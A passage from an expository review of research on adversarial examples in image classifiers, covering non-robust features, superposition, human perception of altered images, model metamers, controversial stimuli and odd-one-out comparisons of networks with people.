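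Goodfellow and colleagues also tried adversarial training, which trains the network on altered pictures with their correct labels and keeps generating new ones to fool the current version. The error rate on altered digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same size barely helped, leaving the error rate between 86% and 90%.

The linear argument only partly fits deep networks. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that a network's response bends considerably even close to a photograph, and more in the direction of an attack than in a random direction. The linear formula is good enough for making adversarial examples, but it does not fully explain them. It also does not show whether the added pattern is just a quirk of one network's weights or occurs, too faintly for people to see, in real photographs of the new category.

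### Learning from labels that look wrong

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, devised an experiment to find out:

1. They trained a network in the usual way on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories.
2. For each training photograph, they picked a category at random and altered the picture slightly until the network assigned it to that category. A dog might now count as a ship, although it still looked like a dog.
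3. They stored each altered picture under its new label, so that to a person nearly the whole collection seemed mislabeled.
4. They trained a new network on this collection alone.
5. They tested the new network on ordinary, unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

The new network classified 63.3% of the ordinary photographs correctly, compared with 95.3% for normal training and 10% for guessing. On a reduced version of ImageNet, it reached 87.9%, compared with 96.6% for normal training.

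They also ran a version with fixed labels, in which every dog was labeled, say, "horse" and every horse "ship." Here the visible animal predicted the assigned label perfectly during training, so the network could have ignored the alterations. If it had, it would have called ordinary dogs "horse" and scored close to zero. It instead scored 43.7% on CIFAR-10 and 64.4% on the reduced ImageNet. These scores are lower than those for random labels but more convincing, because everything a person could see in the training pictures pointed to the wrong answer.

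The alterations toward "ship" must therefore contain something that also occurs in ordinary photographs of ships and that a network can use to recognize many of them. If the alterations had only exploited quirks of the first network, the second would have learned nothing useful about real ships.

Ilyas and colleagues call such patterns non-robust features. Their definition treats a feature as a function $f$ that turns a picture $x$ into a number, with an average of zero over all pictures. For two categories, labeled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

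$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \geq \rho > 0$$

It is robustly useful if it still agrees, on average, after the worst permitted change $\delta$ to each picture:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\right] \geq \gamma > 0$$

A non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second. People choose the set of permitted changes, $\Delta$, usually to cover changes that a person would ignore. Ordinary training does not use $\Delta$.

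The alterations might slightly strengthen visible features of the new category, and the second network could learn from those. Ilyas and colleagues cite a follow-up by Gabriel Goh, who found that this accounts for a small amount of accuracy in the random-label version. It can hardly explain the fixed-label result, where the visible features pointed strongly to the wrong category. The experiment also doesn't show that every adversarial example uses a real pattern. Preetum Nakkiran built some that apparently don't, and a network trained on them did not learn to classify ordinary photographs well.

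### Telling a real pattern from a quirk

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the experiment with similar results and looked for a way to separate the two kinds. To identify the quirks, which they call "adversarial bugs," they trained four more copies of the attacked network, with the same design and data but different random starting weights, and showed these copies each photograph before and after the attack.

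The score is the change in the copies' average answer relative to the usual difference between ordinary photographs of the two categories. A score near 1 means that the copies also classify the altered picture as a different category, so the attack probably uses a pattern in the data. A score near 0 means that the attack changed only the attacked network's answer. On CIFAR-10, many successful weak attacks exploited bugs in the attacked network, while stronger attacks mostly used patterns in the data.

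A second check needs no extra networks. Crawford and colleagues altered the pictures with the same kinds of random flips, crops, small rotations and color shifts used to train the network. After these changes, pictures from an ordinary PGD attack kept their false label 95.1% of the time. Pictures designed to fool only one network kept it 3.9% of the time and returned to their original label 85.7% of the time.

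An investigator can run both checks on a suspicious pattern, but a pass shows only that networks trained on the same data use it. A watermark or camera fault that happened to correlate with one category would also pass.

Removing non-robust features from a collection of images is also harder than the 2019 results suggested. Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained network as a filter. For each training photograph, they took an unrelated picture and altered it until the filter network's activations just before the final scores matched those for the photograph. An ordinary network trained on the resulting pictures had some resistance to attack. When Crawford and colleagues tried this method against attacks that changed each pixel value by up to 8/255, the network's accuracy was 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for an adversarially trained network. They found that the filtered pictures still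 contained non-robust features.

### Features that share space

One explanation for adversarial examples is that networks rely on non-robust features in photographs. Another concerns how networks store what they learn. A layer with 512 units can have at most 512 directions at right angles to each other. Networks seem to store more features than that by letting the features' directions overlap, which researchers call superposition.

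Suppose that a layer stores each feature $i$ along a direction $\mathbf{v}_i$ of length 1, with strength $a_i$. Reading out feature $j$ then gives

$$\mathbf{v}_j \cdot \mathbf{h} = a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i\,(\mathbf{v}_j \cdot \mathbf{v}_i)$$

where $\mathbf{h}$ is the layer's list of activations. The sum on the right is interference from other features. An ordinary photograph activates few features at once, so the interference stays small. An attacker can activate many features slightly and choose them so that their interference adds up. If 100 features each overlap with "ship" by 0.1, and each rises by 0.1, the reading for "ship" rises by 1. This is the same arithmetic as for the pixels, applied inside the network.

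Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the idea on toy models trained to compress 100 artificial features into 20 numbers and then restore them. Rarer features clash less often, so a model stores more of them. Gorton and Lewis could therefore control the amount of superposition by changing how rare the features were. Models with more superposition were easier to fool, except for a dip where the features lay in opposite pairs. Making models harder to fool through adversarial training, in turn, reduced superposition.

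Gorton and Lewis could test only part of this theory on real image networks, because nobody has a way to set the amount of superposition in one. They compared ResNet-18s that had been adversarially trained to different degrees on ImageNet, and estimated superposition by how accurately a sparse autoencoder could reconstruct the activations. The autoencoder made smaller errors on the more robust networks, which they take as a sign of less superposition. But activations that vary in fewer directions would also be easier to reconstruct, whether or not features overlap. Gorton and Lewis also counted the autoencoder features active in the last layer of a network. A PGD attack raised the average from 126 to 351, as the theory predicts, but a single-step attack raised it only to 128.

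Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, first released in October 2025, made the prediction more exact. In a small artificial classifier, they calculated the best attack from the overlaps between categories. The attacks PGD found pointed in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 means the same direction. When the layer had a separate dimension for every category, all 1,000 attempted attacks failed. The overlaps also affected whether an attack on one model worked on another. Attacks carried over in 98% of cases when the data forced separately trained models into the same arrangement, and in 5% when the data left the arrangement free.

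Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers on photographs, adding a layer that compressed the activations into a few numbers before the final scores. An attack that changed the network's answer from "truck" to "car" also raised the score for "ship" and lowered the one for "horse," roughly as predicted from the overlaps between these categories. The correlation between predicted and actual side effects was 0.89 when the layer compressed ten categories into two numbers, but only 0.16 when it used ten numbers. Compressing to two numbers also cut accuracy on unaltered pictures from 89.3% to 58.7%, so the predictions worked best in a network too inaccurate for most uses. Without the added layer, the correlation ranged from 0.14 to 0.79, depending on how strongly the activations had been compressed by weight decay, a training setting that keeps weights small. They conclude that superposition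 is sufficient to make a network vulnerable but not necessary.

In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) tried to connect the two explanations. Elimadi gave a toy model 30 strong features to represent robust ones and 70 weak features to represent non-robust ones. Adversarial training made the model drop exactly the 70 weak features at all four levels of rarity tested. Ordinary training dropped none at two of those levels. With fewer features to store, the adversarially trained model needed less superposition.

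The match was perfect partly because of the setup. The strong features were 30 times the size of the weak ones, and the permitted attack grew with the overall size of the input. An attacker could therefore shift a weak feature by several times its largest possible value, so keeping it would have done little to help the model. Real non-robust features may not separate so clearly from robust ones.

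| Claim | Toy models | Image networks |
|---|---|---|
| Superposition makes a model easier to fool | Shown by varying superposition directly | Overlaps predict the attack's side effects, strongly only when activations are compressed |
| Adversarial training reduces superposition | Measured directly | Estimated from autoencoder errors in ResNet-18 |
| It does so by dropping non-robust features | Shown for features built to be weak | Not tested by Elimadi |

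The results with the mislabeled photographs fit both explanations. A second network could learn from the photographs because they contain faint patterns typical of ships, or because they contain mixtures of other features that overlap with "ship" in both networks. Stevinson and colleagues found that networks with different starting weights develop similar overlaps, so the second explanation is realistic. Both explanations may be right, since a network that learns a faint pattern from the data still has to store it somewhere.

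### Ignoring what is in plain sight

People can overlook patterns that aren't faint. In *Feature blindness*, Malhotra, Dujmović and Bowers (2022) taught people and CNNs to sort artificial figures into five categories. Each figure was made of colored patches grouped into segments. In one set of experiments, the overall shape indicated the category in 80% of the training pictures, while a second feature indicated it in all of them. Depending on the experiment, the second feature was the position and color of one patch, the color of one segment, the size of the patches, or the color of the whole figure.

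To find out what the participants had learned, Malhotra and colleagues showed them figures with the second feature but no coherent shape. When that feature was patch position, segment color or patch size, people scored between 18% and 24% (guessing would give 20%). They had learned the shape and missed a clearly visible feature that worked better. The CNN relied almost entirely on the better feature, even when it had first learned from repainted photographs to prefer shape, and even when only its last layer could still change.

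People did somewhat better when shape was useless from the start:

| Only feature that gave away the category | People's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Color of the whole figure | 99% |
| Size of the patches | 52% |
| Color of one segment | 21% |
| Position and color of one patch | 17% |

The CNN learned all four. In a further experiment, Malhotra and colleagues told people which feature to look for, showed each picture for three seconds instead of one and offered a larger bonus. Accuracy for segment color and patch position stayed at chance. Memory is the likely obstacle, because a person has to compare several colors or positions with those in earlier pictures and remember which goes with which category. Each group had only ten people, and practice on more than the 300 training pictures might have helped. Still, the result suggests that someone looking through a model's training pictures for a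 shortcut can know what kind of feature to look for and fail to learn which value goes with which category.

### How much people do see

Some psychologists have argued that people understand adversarial images better than is usually assumed. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, showed people 48 of the images that Nguyen and colleagues had evolved to fool AlexNet, and asked them to guess which of two labels the network had chosen. Participants were right 74% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance, and 98% of them did better than chance. When they had all 48 labels to choose from, 88% still did better than chance.

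The 88% sounds like broad agreement with the network, but it counts people, whatever the number of images on which they agreed. Someone who matched the network on two images out of 48 was already above chance. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, recalculated the results as average agreement:

| Pictures | Options | Average agreement | Chance |
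|---|---|---|---|
| Fooling images, with a random wrong label | 2 | 74% | 50% |
| Fooling images, with the network's second choice | 2 | 62% | 50% |
| Fooling images, with all labels | 48 | 10% | 2% |
| Colored static | 8 | 29% | 12.5% |
| Altered handwritten digits | 9 | 16% | 11% |
| Photographs with a small patch of noise | 2 | 73% | 50% |
| Objects with an altered surface, from three angles | 2 | 60% | 50% |

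People agree with the network more often than chance would predict in every row, but with 48 labels they disagree on nine images out of ten. A few easy pictures, such as one that clearly shows a chain-link fence, account for much of the agreement.

Dujmović and colleagues suspected that people were using simple clues such as color to rule out labels, so they tested ten of the images with wrong labels that fitted the same clues. For a glowing orange curve that the network called a volcano, the alternatives were a lighter, a missile and a table lamp. Agreement with the network fell from 49.8% with randomly chosen alternatives to 28.5%, where chance was 25%. The network had chosen from all 1,000 labels with more than 99% confidence. People can see some of what the network responds to in these pictures, but usually not enough to identify its label.

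Most of these alterations are easy to see. Zhou and Firestone doubt that people could decipher tiny changes spread over a whole photograph. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues tested such changes in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023). In one experiment, 389 people saw two versions of the same photograph, for instance of an omelet. One version was altered to make networks more likely to answer "cat," and the other toward a different category. Participants had unlimited time to say which looked more like a cat.

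When no pixel value changed by more than 2 steps out of 255, people picked the version altered toward the category in question 52% of the time, against 50% by chance. A network not used to make the alterations picked it 85.3% of the time. The effect on people was statistically reliable but small. Its Cohen's *d*, the average effect divided by the spread between people, was 0.18, and 0.2 conventionally counts as small. The effect grew with larger alterations, and people's choices averaged about 5 to 7 percentage points above chance across limits from 2 to 16 steps.

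Veerabadran and colleagues designed their alterations to fool several networks at once. If Crawford and colleagues are right, such alterations are more likely to use patterns in the data than quirks of one network, so the results provide little evidence about whether people respond to those quirks.

In another experiment, participants compared alterations made with a vision transformer to alterations made with a CNN, and they clearly preferred the transformer's as examples of the target category (*d* = 0.91). The transformer's alterations followed the edges in the photograph more closely, and the more edges an alteration contained, the more likely people were to pick that version. They may have been responding to slight changes in outline, the kind of cue people tend to favor anyway.

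People do perceive these patterns to some extent. But an effect of two percentage points shows up only over many trials, so an investigator cannot practically use it to spot the pattern in a single photograph.

### Traces in generated images

A program that separates generated images from photographs is also a classifier, so it may use any pattern that differs between the two. For example, when a diffusion model's decoder enlarges the latent image, it can leave faint patterns that repeat at regular intervals. These may be invisible in the picture but stand out when a program breaks it down into waves of different lengths. Photographs have traces from the camera's sensor and from the processing that turns its readings into colors.

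A detector can also learn a difference unrelated to how the images were made. If all the photographs in its training set are JPEG files and none of the generated images are, compression artifacts alone are enough to tell them apart. Before trusting a reported accuracy, an investigator should check that both sets had the same formats, sizes and subjects. Testing the detector on generators absent from its training set shows whether it has learned traits that generators share or only the traces of particular ones.

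A generated picture may look flawless to a person and still contain a trace that a program can detect, just as the altered dogs still looked like dogs. Claims about how well people recognize generated pictures also need the details that changed the meaning of the fooling-image results, especially the average accuracy, the chance level and how the researchers chose the pictures. Studies should report accuracy separately for photographs and generated pictures. In a test with equal numbers of each, someone who calls every picture a photograph gets 50% right without detecting any generated ones.

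## Building images on which models and people disagree

An adversarial example changes a network's answer while the picture stays almost the same to people. Researchers can also do the reverse by synthesizing an image that differs from a given photograph but produces nearly the same activations in the network. Such images, called model metamers, show which differences between images don't affect the network's response. A controversial stimulus is an image that makes two networks confidently give different answers. It shows where each network's boundary between categories lies, and people's answers show whether either boundary matches theirs. Researchers can use metamers and controversial stimuli without first suspecting a particular cue.

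### How to make a metamer

The word comes from color science. Two lights can contain different wavelengths and still look identical, because they have the same effect on the eye's three kinds of color sensor. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, applied the idea to the layers of a network:

1. They ran a photograph through the network and recorded the activations of one layer.
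2. They made a picture of random noise, with every value close to mid-gray.
3. They calculated which small change to each pixel would bring the noise picture's activations closer to the photograph's, and made that change. They repeated this 24,000 times without altering the network's weights.
4. They checked the match. The two sets of activations had to be more alike than chance would explain, judging by a million random pairs of training images, and the network had to put both pictures in the same category.
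5. They showed the finished picture to people and asked what it was.

The quantity that the third step reduces is the loss:

$$L(x') = \frac{\lVert A(x) - A(x') \rVert}{\lVert A(x) \rVert}$$

Here $A(x)$ is the list of activations for the photograph and $A(x')$ is the list for the synthetic picture. A loss of zero would mean a perfect match. Later layers depend only on the output of the matched layer, so a close match carries through to the final label. Activations in earlier layers can still differ.

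A useful classifier must ignore some differences between pictures, such as whether a cat sits on the left or the right. If a layer ignored only the differences that people ignore when they recognize a cat, every picture whose activations matched those of the cat photograph would still look like a cat. The procedure does not favor strange-looking pictures, so an unrecognizable result means that the layer does not distinguish that picture from the photograph, even though people can.

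### What people see at each depth

Feather and colleagues made metamers of 400 photographs, 25 in each of 16 everyday categories. They used ten networks trained to label objects, five of them on datasets larger than ImageNet. About 20 people took part in each experiment. They saw a picture for 0.3 seconds, then a burst of noise, and then clicked on one of 16 icons.

People easily recognized metamers from the first layers, which closely resembled the original photographs. Recognition then fell from layer to layer. At the last layers it was close to chance (about 6% with 16 options), while people named roughly nine out of ten ordinary photographs correctly. The networks labeled the metamers as reliably as the photographs. Many metamers from later layers looked like noise, and people's wrong answers had no detectable pattern, so people were not consistently seeing some other object.

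Several obvious explanations failed. Networks trained without labels, to give similar activations to different crops of the same photograph, had the same problem. So did networks trained on the repainted photographs that Geirhos and colleagues used to encourage a preference for shape, so a preference for texture cannot be the main cause. How closely a metamer's activations matched those of the original image did not predict whether people could recognize it.

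Programs that generate images to show what a network responds to often penalize rough, noisy pixels. When Feather and colleagues added such a penalty, people recognized more of the metamers, though still far fewer than the original photographs. The penalty also made the network's activations for the metamers match those for the photographs less closely.

A network can pass this test and still be a poor model of human vision. A program that returned its input unchanged would pass, because its metamers would be identical to the original images, but it would recognize nothing. Failing the test is more informative. Suppose someone claims that a late layer encodes the shape of a cat's head. If a metamer produces the same activations in that layer but contains no such shape, the layer doesn't need the shape to respond as it did. The network may still respond to cats' heads in ordinary photographs,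 where the shape occurs together with whatever else drives the activations.

### Quirks of a single network

Feather and colleagues also showed each network's metamers to the other networks. Like people, other networks generally could not label metamers made from the late layers of a standard ResNet-50. Across 219 layers from many networks, the metamers that other networks recognized were largely the ones that people recognized. Much of a late layer's insensitivity is therefore specific to its network and is not needed to recognize objects.

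If these quirks differ from network to network, an image made to match in several networks at once should contain fewer of them. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (Lukas, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) tested this by adjusting an image for ten steps toward a match in one network, then ten in the next, and so on for 40,000 steps. The layers matched were at 20%, 50% and 80% of each network's depth.

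At 80% depth, single networks mostly produced unrecognizable images. A set of four CNNs (AlexNet, two ResNets and ConvNeXt) produced recognizable ones, as did three adversarially trained CNNs. On average, other networks assigned the expected label to 42% of the late metamers, compared with less than 20% in most earlier experiments. A set of four ordinary vision transformers still failed, so either transformers share some quirks or four transformers are too few to cancel their quirks out.

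Lukas and colleagues used about 25 other networks as judges instead of human participants. This seems reasonable given how closely networks and people agreed in the earlier study. In their own results, however, the judging networks mislabeled many metamers from adversarially trained transformers, even though these metamers looked natural, often like a clean reconstruction of the photograph. "Recognizable" in a study of this kind may therefore mean recognizable to networks rather than to people, so it helps to check which is meant.

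A recognizable image generated jointly from a set of networks also doesn't show that any one of them matches human vision. Each network still has its own metamers that look like noise, and the joint search avoids them. Someone who wants to know how a particular model could fail needs metamers generated from that model alone.

Ono, Yamashita and colleagues (2026), in *Family-Constrained Metamers Reveal Symmetric and Antisymmetric Organization of Visual Encoding Models*, looked for properties that similar networks share but that are not common to all networks. They sorted 80 networks into 15 families by design and fitted each network to predict recorded brain responses to photographs. Then they built images meant to leave the predictions of a whole family unchanged. On a scale where 1 is the typical difference between two unrelated photographs, such an image changed the predictions of its own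 family by 0.09 and those of other families by 0.41. The first figure is low because the search for the images used those same networks. The second means that other families also ignored much, but far from all, of what one family ignored. The pattern of which families' images worked on which other families was nearly the same for different sets of photographs.

### Could people have such quirks too?

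The metamer test may be unfair to networks, because nobody can record all the activity in a person's visual system and build an image to match it. If somebody could, the image might look like noise to everyone else. Feather and colleagues answer that changes to a network's training or design made its metamers much easier to recognize, so a system can recognize objects without having large quirks. This shows that quirks can shrink, but not how large they are in people.

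Kamao, Ono and colleagues (2025), in *MAME*, studied human metamers more directly. Their program changes a photograph in steps until a viewer can tell it from the original, using the viewer's last answer to make each new picture. A network supplies only the directions of change, in this case the texture statistics of three layers in an adversarially trained ResNet-50. People were less sensitive to changes in the first layer's statistics than to changes in the late layers' statistics. Kamao and colleagues conclude that people and the network match worse at the early stage.

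This result need not contradict the finding that early metamers are easy to recognize, because the two studies measured different things. Feather and colleagues looked for differences that people notice but that don't affect the network's response, while Kamao and colleagues looked for differences that affect the network's response but that people miss. Kamao and colleagues also asked people whether two pictures looked the same, instead of what the pictures showed. An early layer that keeps almost every detail of the image would do well on the first test and badly on the second.

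### Making two networks disagree

Metamers concern one network at a time. To compare networks as models of human vision, Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, searched for images that divide them. For networks A and B and categories $a$ and $b$, they adjusted the pixels of a noise image to raise this score:

$$c(x) = \min\{\,p_A(a \mid x),\; 1 - p_A(b \mid x),\; p_B(b \mid x),\; 1 - p_B(a \mid x)\,\}$$

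The score is the smallest of the four values, so it is high only if A assigns high confidence to $a$ and low confidence to $b$, while B does the opposite. Researchers don't have to know the correct answer in advance, because if one network classifies an image as a 3 and the other as a 7, at least one must differ from people's judgment.

When two models disagree about an image, both may also disagree with people. Golan and colleagues tested nine models of handwritten digits and seven models that classify small photographs. When they made images on which two ordinary classifiers disagreed, people generally saw nothing recognizable in them, so both classifiers usually differed from people. Kriegeskorte says in the Zuckerman Institute's *Why are Scientists Looking to Provoke Disagreement Among AI Models* (2026) that his group usually finds that all its current models are wrong, though some less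 so than others.

The models that came closest to people's judgments had learned both what images of each category look like and how to tell the categories apart. On the small photographs, adversarially trained networks came second overall, but on the controversial images alone they did not differ reliably from the leading model.

### Disagreements that people can judge

Unrecognizable images are awkward for testing category boundaries, because ordinary training teaches a classifier to tell lions from race cars but not how to handle noise. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) therefore searched only among images that contain object-like forms. They adjusted the inputs to BigGAN, a GAN trained on ImageNet, instead of the pixels.

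BigGAN turns 128 random numbers and a description of the desired category into a picture. Reznik and colleagues varied those 128 numbers and two more, which set the mixture of the two categories in question. In each round, an evolutionary algorithm tried 22 combinations, scored the resulting pictures and moved the search toward the better ones, for up to 500 rounds. The score, which the algorithm tried to make as small as possible, was

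$$\mathcal{L} = -\log f_\theta(A \mid x) - \log f_\phi(B \mid x)$$

where $f_\theta(A \mid x)$ is the confidence of the first network in category $A$ and $f_\phi(B \mid x)$ that of the second network in category $B$. If both are 90% confident, the score is 0.21. If one is 99% confident and the other 1%, it is 4.6, so certainty in one network can't make up for doubt in the other. The search needs only the networks' confidences, so an investigator could run it on a model that is available only through an online interface, provided that the interface returns them.

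Reznik and colleagues used two CNNs (ResNet-101 and ConvNeXt-L) and two transformers (ViT-B/16 and Swin-L), all adversarially trained on ImageNet. They combined the six possible pairs of networks with 56 ordered pairs of categories, such as lion and race car, and kept the three most controversial images for each combination, or 1,008 in total. Sixty participants judged 168 images each, so every image had ten judgments. Participants chose between the two category labels, with no time limit, and marked each choice as certain, hesitating or guessing.

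| What predicts a participant's choice | Images | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the four networks | Built against that network | 48.6–51.3% |
| Majority of the other nine viewers | The same images | 85.0–86.8% |
| Each of the four networks | Built against other networks | 64.6–72.0% |
| 17 further networks, on average | All | 67.3% |
| One other viewer, on average | All | 81.3% |

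The second row is an estimate of the human noise ceiling, the best result that any model could reach given that people differ among themselves and sometimes slip. It is higher than the agreement between two individuals because a majority evens out individual slips. If each viewer has a 90% chance of choosing the more popular label for an image, a prediction of that label is right 90% of the time. Two viewers agree only when both choose it or both don't:

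$$0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.82$$

The majority's score is therefore the right benchmark for how much a network could still improve, and the score between individuals is the right benchmark for whether its responses could be mistaken for another person's.

Ambiguity doesn't explain the first row, although some of the images are ambiguous and participants could not answer "neither." Where all ten viewers agreed, the four networks matched them 45.3% to 54.5% of the time. Where participants were certain, the figures were 48.0% to 52.6%. A finer measure that took confidence into account showed a weak match with people for the two CNNs and no reliable match for the transformers.

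### Why selected images make a network look worse

Suppose two networks each agree with people on 99 out of 100 pictures and make their one mistake on different pictures. A search for pictures on which the networks disagree would collect only those two. Each network would be right about one of them and score 50%, although it agrees with people on 99% of the full set.

The two networks used to make each image gave opposite answers, and participants had to choose one of the two labels, so every choice matched exactly one network. The four networks' average rate of agreement with participants therefore had to be about 50%, however good or bad the networks were, and the published figures do average 50.0%. These near-chance figures are weak evidence of how often the networks disagree with people on ordinary photographs.

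The experiment could have shown that one network matched people better than the others. Reznik and colleagues simulated viewers whose choices followed the preferences of one of the four networks, with a realistic amount of variation. That network then predicted 85.5% to 87.9% of the choices on images built against it. With real viewers, no network's boundaries were clearly closer to people's than the others'. That result is informative, as is the finding that a search through fairly natural images could produce hundreds of clear disagreements.

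The 17 further networks avoid most of this problem. All were adversarially trained, but Reznik and colleagues did not use them to make or choose the images, and excluded any closely related to the original four. Nothing in the design forced these networks toward 50%. They matched individual viewers 67.3% of the time, 14 percentage points less than viewers matched one another on the same images, so the difficulty of the images can't account for the gap. The networks also agreed with each other only 67.2% of the time, so they do not share one consistent alternative to the human boundary.

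Even 67.3% may be lower than the agreement on ordinary pictures. At least one adversarially trained network got each image wrong by human standards, and networks with similar training may make the same mistake. Anyone who tests a model this way should report one figure for images built against that model, which shows how much disagreement a deliberate search can find, and another for images built against other models, which is closer to the disagreement that occurs by chance.

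### Whether adversarial training makes networks see as people do

Adversarial training clearly helps in some respects. In Feather and colleagues' experiments, it made metamers easier for people to recognize in every vision network tested, while training with random noise of the same size did not. Other networks also recognized these metamers more often, which suggests that the training removed quirks instead of replacing them with new ones. People still didn't always recognize metamers made from late layers, and choosing among only 16 icons makes badly distorted pictures seem more recognizable than they are.

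The training requires only that every picture very close to a photograph of a cat keep the label "cat." The metamer test instead requires that every picture the network treats like that photograph also look like a cat to people. A network can fully meet the training requirement and still label a great deal of noise "cat." The training also uses only pictures within a small distance of the training photographs, 4/255 per pixel value for Reznik and colleagues' four networks, and their controversial images lie outside that range.

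Greater resistance to attack does not reliably bring a network closer to people. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, Feather and colleagues found only a weak correlation (0.31) between how well a network resisted attacks and how often people recognized its metamers, and this could have been due to chance. They also compared two modified versions of AlexNet that resisted attacks equally well. People recognized the metamers much more often when they came from the version with extra smoothing before each reduction in resolution. Reznik and colleagues found no reliable link between resistance and agreement with people among their 17 networks. With so few networks, both studies could have missed a moderate effect.

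Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, did find a clear trend, in 18 networks that classify small photographs. They started from random noise many times and adjusted it until a network was more than 90% confident in a category. Then they estimated in how many independent directions the resulting images varied. Their measure is

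$$d = \frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

where $\lambda_j$ is the amount of variation along direction $j$. If the images vary equally in ten directions and not at all in the others, $d$ is 10. For an ordinary network, $d$ was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072. For the most resistant networks it was about 250, and for real photographs of one category about 10. Most of the images looked like noise. In a network that withstood attacks on 71% of test photographs, a few categories with especially low values produced recognizable horses, dogs and deer. In one that withstood 43%, no category did.

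These results suggest that a large gain in resistance can bring a network closer to people, at least for small photographs in ten categories. But Salvatore and colleagues judged the images by eye, without participants, and their comparison with photographs exaggerates the gap. People would recognize a cat in a drawing, or in a photograph with faint noise added in any of the 3,072 directions, so the images that people call cats vary in far more than ten directions. The starting noise also varies in every direction, and a slight change to it is enough to make an ordinary network confident, so the finished images keep most of that variation. The figure of 3,060 is best read as a sign that an ordinary network can be made confident from almost any starting point.

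## Comparing how models and people group images and where they look

Two networks can give every photograph the same label and still differ in which photographs they treat as alike. One may place a picture of a lizard close to a picture of a dog, since both show animals, while the other places it closer to a picture of a cabbage, since both are green and rough. Comparing labels doesn't reveal this difference, so researchers also compare how models and people group images, which regions they rely on, and which images they get wrong. Most of these tests use photographs or simple distortions of them, so researchers don't first need to create images tailored to a particular model.

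### The odd one out

In an odd-one-out task, a person sees three images and picks the one least like the other two. The instructions usually don't define similarity, so the answers show which properties matter most to people by default.

A program can work out a network's answer from its embeddings. An image's embedding is the list of activations it produces in one layer, often the last one before the category scores. The program measures the similarity of each pair of embeddings, for example with the dot product (multiply the matching numbers and add up the results). It then finds the most similar pair, and the remaining image is the odd one out. Suppose that the images show a lizard, a dog and a cabbage:

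| Pair | Similarity | Odd one out if this pair is the most similar |
|---|---|---|
| Lizard and cabbage | 0.62 | Dog |
| Lizard and dog | 0.41 | Cabbage |
| Dog and cabbage | 0.18 | Lizard |

The network's answer is the dog, while most people would probably pick the cabbage. Applying the softmax formula to the three similarities gives the dog 41%, the cabbage 33% and the lizard 26%. The network's preference is weak, which an investigator should know before drawing strong conclusions from the disagreement.

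### Appearance and meaning

Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensions Underlying the Representational Alignment of Deep Neural Networks with Humans*, used this task to find out which properties drive the groupings. They took 4.7 million published human answers about photographs of 1,854 objects from a collection called THINGS. For VGG-16, a CNN trained on ImageNet, they generated answers to 20 million random triplets drawn from 24,102 photographs of the same objects.

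A program then gave each object a list of numbers and adjusted the lists until their dot products predicted the answers, once for people and once for the network. The numbers could not be negative, and the program kept most of them near zero, so each object had a few properties that could only add to its similarity with other objects. This produced 68 dimensions for people and 70 for VGG-16.

To interpret a dimension, researchers look at the images with the highest values on it. Some of VGG-16's dimensions concerned meaning, such as food or technology, and others concerned appearance, such as round, green or stringy. Two experts sorted all the dimensions this way. Meaning clearly dominated in people, while VGG-16 had a larger share of dimensions that described appearance or mixed the two. Four other networks showed the same pattern.

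A network can therefore represent that a lizard is an animal and still group it with the cabbage. In the simplest case, being animals adds $a$ to the similarity of lizard and dog, and being green adds $g$ to the similarity of lizard and cabbage. The odd one out is the cabbage if $a$ is larger and the dog if $g$ is larger.

A preference for appearance can involve shape as well as texture. VGG-16's dimensions included roundness, boxiness and tube shape, so the network had learned something about shape, although networks of this kind mostly classify images by texture in the cue-conflict test. The dimensions' labels can also mislead, because the top images may all fit "animals" while images further down do not. When Mahner and colleagues compared the network's dimensions directly with people's, the network's were less consistent than their top images had suggested.

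### Training on human judgments

Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues argue in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024, published in *Nature* in November 2025) that networks lack the human hierarchy of categories. People distinguish one dog breed from another, but they also group dogs with fish because both are animals. Networks capture the fine distinctions fairly well but the broad groupings much less systematically. For example, a standard ViT-B placed lizards near some plants and fruits that shared their texture, color or background.

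The proposed remedy, AligNet, uses a limited set of human answers to produce a much larger one:

1. Muttenthaler and colleagues took a large pretrained vision model and fitted a linear transformation to its embeddings, so that its odd-one-out answers on THINGS, and its uncertainty about them, came closer to people's. This "teacher" matched 61.7% of the human answers. Because people disagree with each other, the best possible score was about 66.7%.
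2. They ran the teacher on ImageNet, sorted the images into clusters, and used the clusters to draw triplets that typically contained two related images and a less related one. The teacher gave each possible answer a probability. The result is the AligNet dataset.
3. They trained other networks, the "students", to reproduce these probabilities.

For a test, they collected new human answers to three kinds of triplet.

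| Kind of triplet | Students before | Students after | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadly different categories | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| Subtle differences within one category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| Across a category boundary | 70–94% | Up to 93% | 89% |

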